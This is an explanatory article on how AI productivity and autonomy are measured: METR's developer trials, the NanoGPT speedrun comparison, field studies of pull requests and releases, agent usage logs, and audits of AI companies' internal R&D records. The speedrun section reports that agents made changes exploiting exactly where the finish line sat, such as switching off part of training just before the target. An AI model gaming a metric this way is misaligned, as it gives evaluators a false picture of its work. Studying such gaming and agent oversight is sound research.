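In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied real work instead of made-up exercises. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on mature projects of their own. They described each task before starting it. METR then randomly assigned the task to be done with or without AI allowed, and the developers recorded how long it took them. METR paid them $150 an hour.

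Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use the AI tools of February to June 2025. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the data are compatible with either a small or a large slowdown. The developers wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. This error in their self-reports remains more relevant than the slowdown, which applies to tools that few developers still use.

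### Why the second trial is hard to compare with the first

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
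| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the newer intervals are consistent with no effect, and they are too wide to show how fast uplift is changing. Estimated uplift rose from 0.84 to 1.22, a factor of 1.45. If the two measurements are about six months apart and their errors are independent, this implies a doubling time of 11 months, but the intervals allow anything from six months to seven years.

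The bigger problem is that developers chose whether to take part and which tasks to submit. More and more developers refuse to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expect the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who stayed told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

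This kind of selection can hide progress completely. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, ordinary tasks take nine hours and tasks that suit agents take two. The developer submits only the ordinary ones.

| | Ordinary tasks | Tasks that suit agents | True change in time | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | 2 | −24% | −10% |
| Second year | 6 | 4 | −38% | −10% |

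The agents improved a great deal between the two years, but the trial measured the same effect in both. METR therefore considers its newer estimates a likely lower bound. Some people stayed out of the trial because they disliked working without AI, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably drove away more of them. METR expects this selection to get worse as agents improve.

Agents also make the time measurements less reliable. Some developers worked on another task while an agent was busy, so they couldn't say how long either one had taken. Others told METR that the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

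METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, and the trial method as unreliable. The raw results alone don't establish a speed-up, so that conclusion depends on METR's interviews and the likely direction of the bias. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates the overall speed-up at about 6%. The estimate rises to about 20% after adjusting for the missing developers and tasks, using values chosen to lean high.

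METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. If METR set the tasks itself, developers couldn't hold any back, but the work would be less realistic. If it randomly assigned each person to use AI for everything or nothing, developers' choice of tasks would matter less, but even more people would refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise. Short, well-paid experiments might keep more participants.

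### The expenditure horizon

Another approach compares agents with work that people have already done, so nobody has to work without AI. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on an agent or on a person produces the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it.

The measure requires a problem with a numerical goal, such as making a program faster. Agents often find a few easy gains quickly and then stall, while people keep finding improvements at a steadier rate. As spending rises, people therefore overtake agents. Running the agent twice doesn't double its gains, because the second run tends to find the same easy improvements.

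METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) had earlier explained that such contests are useful for comparing agents with people because the long history of records shows roughly how much effort progress takes people.

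#### What a 1% speedup costs people

METR interviewed two of the most active contributors about six of their records. They had spent around 140 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussions. The result was 10 hours per 1%, but the model had underestimated the effort behind the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

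This figure is very uncertain. The interval around the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone allows costs from about $1,600 to $3,900. METR also left out the research papers that inspired some records, and most of the time contributors spent thinking. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over a year on background thinking and discussion. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per contribution that METR counted in the interviews.

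#### What the agents achieved

Six models each started from a record set in March 2026 and had up to $10,000 for one five-day run. In most runs, experiments on rented chips used 70–90% of the money. METR then repeated the measurements because random variation in training time makes some useless changes look like progress.

After this check, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, and the final version it produced was about 1.5% faster than the starting point. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. METR values the human effort behind the whole contest at $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone have barely affected its progress.

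The horizons change a lot with the amount of time the human work is assumed to take. In the table below, the speedup in brackets is the horizon divided by that time.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3%) | $2,300 (0.9%) |
| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4%) | $9,400 (0.9%) |

Raising the human cost tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR expects the speedup at the crossing point to vary less than the dollar figure. This expectation holds between $2,500 and $10,000, but at $1,000 people overtake the agents before the agents make their main gains.

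The headline figures also include gains from changes that wouldn't be accepted in the contest. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's fit to adopt, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs." Some of the rejected changes took advantage of exactly where the finish line was, for example by switching off part of the training just before the model reached it.

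The expenditure horizon can't yet show how fast agents are improving. A doubling time can't be calculated for a rise from $0 to $3,300, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The starting point will also change, because later records include improvements that agents have already found. If agents someday keep improving as steadily as people do, the curves may never cross, which would leave the horizon undefined. The measure also leaves out people working with agents, which is the usual arrangement and the one uplift measures.

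### A company that doubled its pull requests

Field studies lack random assignment but cover more people over longer periods. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version.

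He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they began using AI tools, and compared that change with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 to 30 pull requests a month after adopting AI, a factor of 1.5, while the coworkers go from 20 to 24, a factor of 1.2. The estimated effect of AI is then a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

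The company reached its goal in the tenth month, but the estimated contribution of AI depends on the calculation.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, including months without any | 2.31× |
| Pull requests written per active developer | 2.09× |
| Effect within developers, nine months after adoption | 1.99× |
| Effect within developers at April 2026 usage, with stricter controls | 1.46× |
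| Average effect by two methods that compare adopters only with people yet to adopt | 1.14× and 1.18× |

The estimates in the first two rows reflect everything that changed at the company. He and colleagues take 1.46 as their main estimate. The two lowest values aren't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and He and colleagues think the methods behind them understate a gain that grows with use. It is clearer that an effect exists than how large it is.

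The gain doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests, which can happen when a company rewards a count. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Still, the company had new code, unlimited tool budgets and managers who pushed for AI, so He and colleagues consider their result an upper bound for the industry. In code older than 2022, the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer code. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on mature projects.

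The gain came with higher spending and more work for reviewers. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by half, and each had twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

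The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure wouldn't reveal slower damage. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output.

### From lines of code to releases

A merged pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effects of AI at six stages of software production, from lines of code to the release of a finished version. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, and used public records and Microsoft's internal data to date each person's first use of an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because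 developers with no recorded AI use at the time might have been using it privately.

The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Interactive agents work alongside the developer, while autonomous agents take a whole task and return a finished proposal. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes.

| Stage | Autocomplete, 2022 | Interactive agents, 2025 | Autonomous agents, 2025 | All three |
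|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that commits, their main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. They got the 180% by adding three effects they had estimated separately, partly on different people, so it isn't a change they observed in one group that started using all three tools. The 30% leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves. It also depends heavily on the tool, since releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of two other agents.

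Progress between generations of tools also shrinks along the chain from lines of code to releases. Autocomplete in 2022 multiplied lines of code by 3.3, and interactive agents in 2025 multiplied them by 8.4, which is 2.6 times as much. The same ratio is 1.5 for commits and 1.1 for releases, so how much progress is measured over those three years depends heavily on which output is counted.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links, steps that people still have to do and that limit the whole process. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one step by A and the human effort at the next step stays the same, then

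output of the next step is multiplied by [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly the next step depends on its input, and ρ depends on how easily more input can replace human effort. They estimate that this substitution is low, which gives ρ = −3. The table uses θ = 0.5 as an example.

| Code multiplied by | Next step multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.26 |
| any larger number | 1.26 |

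After the first doubling of code output, more code adds almost nothing until review speeds up. The company that He and colleagues describe responded by automating most of its reviews. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests that firms move people to the late stages. If such changes work, releases could rise quickly without another jump in coding ability.

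Some of the fading may come from how output is measured. Agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines, and a release can contain one new feature or twenty. Developers may also adopt a tool just before a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did.

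The gains are even smaller in measures beyond the number of releases. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and, to varying degrees, on other marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four marketplaces studied. Later outcomes, such as revenue per employee, depend on customers as well as production.

### Whether uplift can serve as a yearly series

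Tracking uplift from year to year would require a stable baseline, and working without AI no longer provides one. Few developers still work that way, those who do are unusual, and their skill at it may fade. If they become slower without AI, measured uplift rises even when the agents stay the same.

Uplift also depends on how well people use the tools, and the two field studies point to different reasons for its growth. He and colleagues found that output rose with each developer's accumulated use. They couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because a fictitious model release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These early adopters' gains fell and then levelled off during 2025, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November,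 which suggests that better models mattered more than practice. However, the measurements stop about a month after that release.

Surveys are easy to repeat. In one by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. They gave all three numbers in the same survey, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast. METR's own staff, who know how inaccurate the developers' estimates were in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Anthropic's surveys of its own employees share the weakness of relying on respondents' own estimates.

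A trial could instead assign tasks at random to this year's agent or last year's. Developers would have less reason to refuse or to hold back tasks, because they would have an agent either way. Each trial would measure one year's improvement, and multiplying the results of successive trials would give a series, much as two benchmarks can be linked through models tested on both. Companies would have to keep old models available, and every trial would have to measure the same stage of production, because a gain in commits one year can't be multiplied by a gain in releases the next.

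## Usage logs from agents in service

AI companies' usage logs record what users and agents do during ordinary work, so studying them doesn't require anyone to work without AI. The basic unit is the turn, which starts when a user sends a prompt and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. A session is a series of turns. Timestamps show how long agents work before stopping and how often people interrupt them, and settings show who lets an agent act without approving each step. To learn which tasks people hand over, the companies have another AI model classify the conversations, so that researchers don't have to read private messages.

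### Longer turns in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers built on the company's public API, through which other programs use its models. The median Claude Code turn stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

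That rise implies a doubling time of about four months, close to METR's 131 days for the time horizon. The similarity means little, because turn length measures how long the agent runs, while the time horizon measures how long tasks take humans. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of Claude Code users doubled within weeks and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

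New users alone can cause such a fall. Suppose newcomers double the number of turns but never start a long one. The longest 0.1% of all turns are then the longest 0.2% of the established users' turns, so the 99.9th percentile drops to what used to be the 99.8th, though nobody has changed how they work.

### Why a longer turn is ambiguous

Leaving out waiting time, a turn's duration depends on two things:

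running time = human time of the task / agent's speed relative to a person

The invented figures below show how running time can mislead.

| | Human time of the task | Agent's speed relative to a person | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 hours | 4× | 30 minutes |
| Harder task, faster agent | 4 hours | 10× | 24 minutes |
| Same task, slower agent | 2 hours | 2.5× | 48 minutes |

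The agent in the second row does twice as much work per prompt, but its turn is shorter. The agent in the third row does no more work per prompt than at the start, but seems to have become more autonomous. Speeds can differ this much in practice. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted of 30 minutes of writing and 15 minutes of running tests, this mode would cut it to 27 minutes. Agents that split a job among several helpers working in parallel also finish sooner.

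Turns also get longer when users trust the agent more. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so if these requests count as stops, users who switch to automatic approval will have longer turns. But turns would also lengthen if Anthropic made automatic approval the default, without any user deciding to trust the agent more.

Some long turns are mostly waiting. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study by Jellyfish Research, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. A long run can also be a sign of trouble. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined 7,581 pull requests written by GitHub's coding agent. The agent tended to take fewer steps before the first human response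 on pull requests that developers merged than on those they didn't.

### Claude Code in other logs

Jellyfish used its customers' Claude Code records. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions with several coding agents, mostly Claude Code, from open-source developers who publish their logs. The table compares the Claude Code turns in all three sources.

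| Source | Users | Median | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users, October 2025 to January 2026 | 45 seconds | from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Jellyfish's customers | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source developers, January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The differences don't show a trend, because the user groups and definitions also differ. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, so its median can't be below one minute. Its durations also include idle gaps.

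In the open-source logs, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration fluctuated, and it was 55 minutes for the period as a whole. If it had kept doubling every four months after January, it would have reached about three hours by September. Over the same months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. So people can hand over much more of their work without a matching increase in turn duration.

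Jellyfish's chart offers little support for its conclusion that newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 can run for longer. The 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 briefly exceeded 150 minutes after the release, but by late April it had settled near 90 minutes, within Opus 4.6's range of 70 to 100.

### Approvals and interruptions

Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

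The people with 750 sessions are unusually heavy users, though. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these people averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, in which case experience explains only part of the difference.

Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that it had failed after another 46% of turns. Both rates stayed roughly level from January to September. The second rate is less certain because it comes from an AI classifier that matched human labels on only 79% of a test sample. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic found that it asked more often than users interrupted, possibly because Baumann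 and colleagues counted uses of a particular question tool, which misses questions asked in ordinary text.

Why people interrupt an agent matters as much as how often they do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their most common reasons for stepping in were a misread task or a wrong turn (65%), a mistaken or needlessly complex solution (54%), and changes that went beyond the request (51%). A falling interruption rate could mean that agents make fewer of these mistakes or that people have stopped watching.

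### Whether agents could handle more autonomy

Anthropic infers a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It argues partly that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas improvements in ability should cause a jump at each release. This isn't conclusive, because users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, which would turn a sudden improvement into a gradual rise. The newsletter Latent Space also notes that turn duration rebounded from its dip when Opus 4.6 was released, which suggests that ability matters.

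Anthropic's other argument is based on its own employees' use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better agents need less help, so these figures would look the same if employees had always given Claude as much freedom as it could handle. The number of interventions also depends on session length, and Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which succeeded.

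The study also compares a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours, but cautions that the two aren't directly comparable. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes, and METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people, so the longest turns may already include tasks near the model's limit. Most turns are far shorter, but a 45-second turn may only answer a small request. The five-hour figure also applies only if users accept failure half the time. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was far shorter.

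New users probably grant agents less autonomy than they could, since automatic approval becomes more common with experience. The evidence that users in general could grant much more autonomy is weak, especially since developers in the open-source logs object to or interrupt about half of all turns. A direct test would randomly assign similar sessions to automatic or manual approval. If the sessions with automatic approval succeeded as often and did no more damage, it would mean that users who approve every step could grant more autonomy.

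### Decisions, actions and expertise

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier lists the important decisions in each session and attributes each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The paper doesn't continue the series of turn durations.

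The study also counts the actions Claude takes per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. This count doesn't depend on the model's speed. The average was about 10. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Expertise here means how well users seem to understand the task, whatever their job. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow. The classifier rates users' expertise on a five-point scale.

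| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | about 30% |

Much of the gap in actions comes from differences in the work. After the study controls for the kind and value of the task, the month, the occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale comes with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to a factor of 1.4, compared with 2.4 in the raw figures. The link between expertise and success may also be partly circular, because the classifier judges expertise partly by whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. A session that goes badly can therefore make its user look like a novice.

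The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated price of the average session's work on a freelance marketplace rose by 27% in six months, which implies a doubling time of about 17 months. The time horizon has grown much faster, but the price estimates are coarse, and people's everyday tasks needn't grow as fast as agents' abilities. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of activity and probably include much of the most autonomous work.

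### The length of the tasks people hand over

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured task length more directly, using logs from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. An AI model estimated how long each request from a sample of individual accounts would take an experienced person. The table shows the share of users who made at least one request above a given length.

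| Estimated human time | December 2025 | May 2026 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% | 1.5 |
| 8 hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% | 2.8 |

These figures describe what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it completed the work. They also depend on how many requests each person makes. If one request in 1,000 would take a person a full day, a user who makes 21 requests a month has a 2.1% chance of making at least one that long, and a user who makes 100 has a 9.5% chance. Heavier use could more than quadruple the share of users who make such a request without any change in the typical request. A better measure would be the share of all requests above each length.

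The time estimates are also rough. On 1,000 programming contest problems, they correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers. Contest problems are short and self-contained, so this result is little help in judging estimates for day-long requests.

The same logs show that a user's total running time can be much longer than any single task. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because the total includes agents running at the same time. Three agents working around the clock would reach that figure, even if every task were short. Among individual users outside the company, 64% never ran two agents at once during the week studied.

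### A comparable series and who could audit it

A comparable series would follow the same mix of users, for instance by always comparing people at their fiftieth session. It would keep the kind of task and the approval setting fixed, count idle time the same way every year, and report the agent's speed alongside the duration of its turns. Whenever the classifier changed, the company would also have to run the new version on old conversations. Researchers at the AI company Perplexity have done part of this by comparing two of its products on matched tasks, as Johnston and colleagues describe.

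The open-source logs show how a changing mix of projects and agents can make improvement hard to measure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, cites an earlier finding by Baumann and colleagues that only 44% of the code agents wrote survived into developers' commits. In their September release, the figure was 59%. Agents may have improved, but the rise could also reflect changes in the sample, because the number of code projects had grown from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%.

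These logs are public, so anyone can check the calculations. But they cover only 589 users, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. They also miss sessions in which the developer threw away all the output. The large data sets belong to the AI companies. The Next Web points out that every figure in the Codex study comes from OpenAI, which has a financial interest in promoting the product. Two of the study's university researchers worked on it as paid contractors for OpenAI.

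In an Anthropic pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage. They received only aggregate data, which isn't enough to check whether the underlying logs are complete or the classifications correct. An independent auditor could recalculate turn durations, approvals and interruptions from anonymised timestamps and settings, which contain no message text. Business customers could do the same for their own staff, since Claude Code can export such records. Checking the estimates of task length and expertise would be harder, because the auditor would need users who consent to having their conversations read.

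## Internal records of AI companies

AI companies' own records include data on unreleased models and the research that produces them. Outsiders can test only the models that companies release, and usage logs mostly record customers' work. When METR examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company had three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that one had finished training in July, another in August or September, and the third in September or October.

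AI companies' internal records show how much AI agents contribute to AI research, which matters because better agents could help build their successors sooner. But the companies decide what to count, what to publish and when to change a definition, and outsiders can rarely recalculate the results.

### Code, research work and staff estimates

The simplest internal measure is the share of code that AI writes. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because companies can differ in which code they count and how they classify code that a person has edited.

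The share of code that AI writes also depends on the total amount of code, which AI inflates. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the engineers' own 20% would be 1.6 times their entire daily output in 2024. That doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation that engineers now mostly direct and review, so either Claude's share was closer to 90% or the two figures cover different code.

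According to Anthropic, the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still argues that it implies coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his modelling. The estimate depends on how output grows with the amount of code. If output grew with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would mean 2.8 times the output. If it grew with the cube root, output would exactly double. The weak-link formula of Demirer and colleagues, with the example values used earlier, gives only 1.26 times the output.

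Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so switching raters could shift the index even if the work stayed the same.

The index can also rise without Claude replacing anyone. If a company had 99 projects led by people and one led by Claude, adding 34 small projects led by Claude would raise Claude's share to 26%, even if the other 99 all continued. Leading a project under supervision also differs from working alone. Rodriguez, in the podcast transcript *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, describes Claude as doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work end to end under human supervision. But METR heard from staff that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

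Two readings are too few to project the index forward. The table starts from a February value of exactly 1%.

| Date | If the gain in percentage points repeats | If the gain in log-odds repeats |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% |
| February 2027 | 51% | 92% |
| August 2027 | 76% | 99.8% |

Staff estimates are the easiest data to collect and the weakest. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. By October, according to The Indian Express, employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months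 earlier.

METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people had put little effort into their answers, and an individual's gain isn't the same as a company's. Someone who becomes 12 times as fast at half of their work, and no faster at the other half, finishes all of it only 1.85 times as fast. If the company has to wait for computing power to test the extra ideas, it gains even less.

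In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more technical measure. thezvi, in *AI #196*, a newsletter issue, reports that the company published how its models' perplexity in pretraining had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

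Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies could compare their values if they all used the same unseen text and the same rules for dividing it into pieces. But perplexity doesn't measure the effect of the later training that teaches a model to act as an agent, and it has a lower limit because no model can predict text perfectly.

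### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside examination of an AI company's internal records so far. METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to prevent a further speed-up.

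METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort was equal to about two and a half full-time people, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the report at length, lists what else METR could see:

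- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents spent on them
- the history of improvements in algorithms, data and the use of computing power
- training compute, staff numbers and records of who had contributed to which advances
- lines of code, pull requests, spending on agents, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously

Anthropic refused a small number of requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

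METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi explains that Anthropic uses the same statistical approach as Epoch AI but adds non-public benchmarks. The AECI can therefore include models that outsiders have never tested, but its values differ from those of the public index, and outsiders can't reproduce them.

METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company made about as much progress in that year as in the previous two. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR's team disagreed about the estimate,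 as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and it is the view of most of the project's staff.

METR gives three ranges for the speed-up, which describe different kinds of uncertainty.

| Range | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8 | Chance variation in the main estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Different choices in the analysis |
| 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version |

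According to Rodriguez, METR tried other statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models. Almost every version still gave a factor of about two.

Anthropic's document on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, but according to Infobae it didn't include data from the newest unreleased models. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore reflects additional data rather than a second acceleration.

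### Catching up or pulling ahead

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Part of Anthropic's speed-up may come from catching up. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in the spring, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that it had broken Anthropic's trend but not the industry's, because earlier Claude models had scored well below OpenAI's and Claude was now only narrowly ahead. For example, if the best score in the industry rises by 14 points a year, a company that starts six points behind and ends the year level has gained 20 points, 1.4 times the industry's gain. After that, its pace has to fall to 14 points a year unless it pulls ahead.

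Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that Naam's comparison was meaningful. The newsletter thezvi accepted the comparison but argued that if Claude models have particular weaknesses that lower their index scores, Mythos Preview should have them too, so a rise to the top would still be a real break in Anthropic's trend. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the catch-up explanation with public data. Rodriguez reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced.

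The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. He estimates that, after allowing for this jump, the trend is only 1.4 times as steep as before. By coincidence, METR got the same number using models from all developers.

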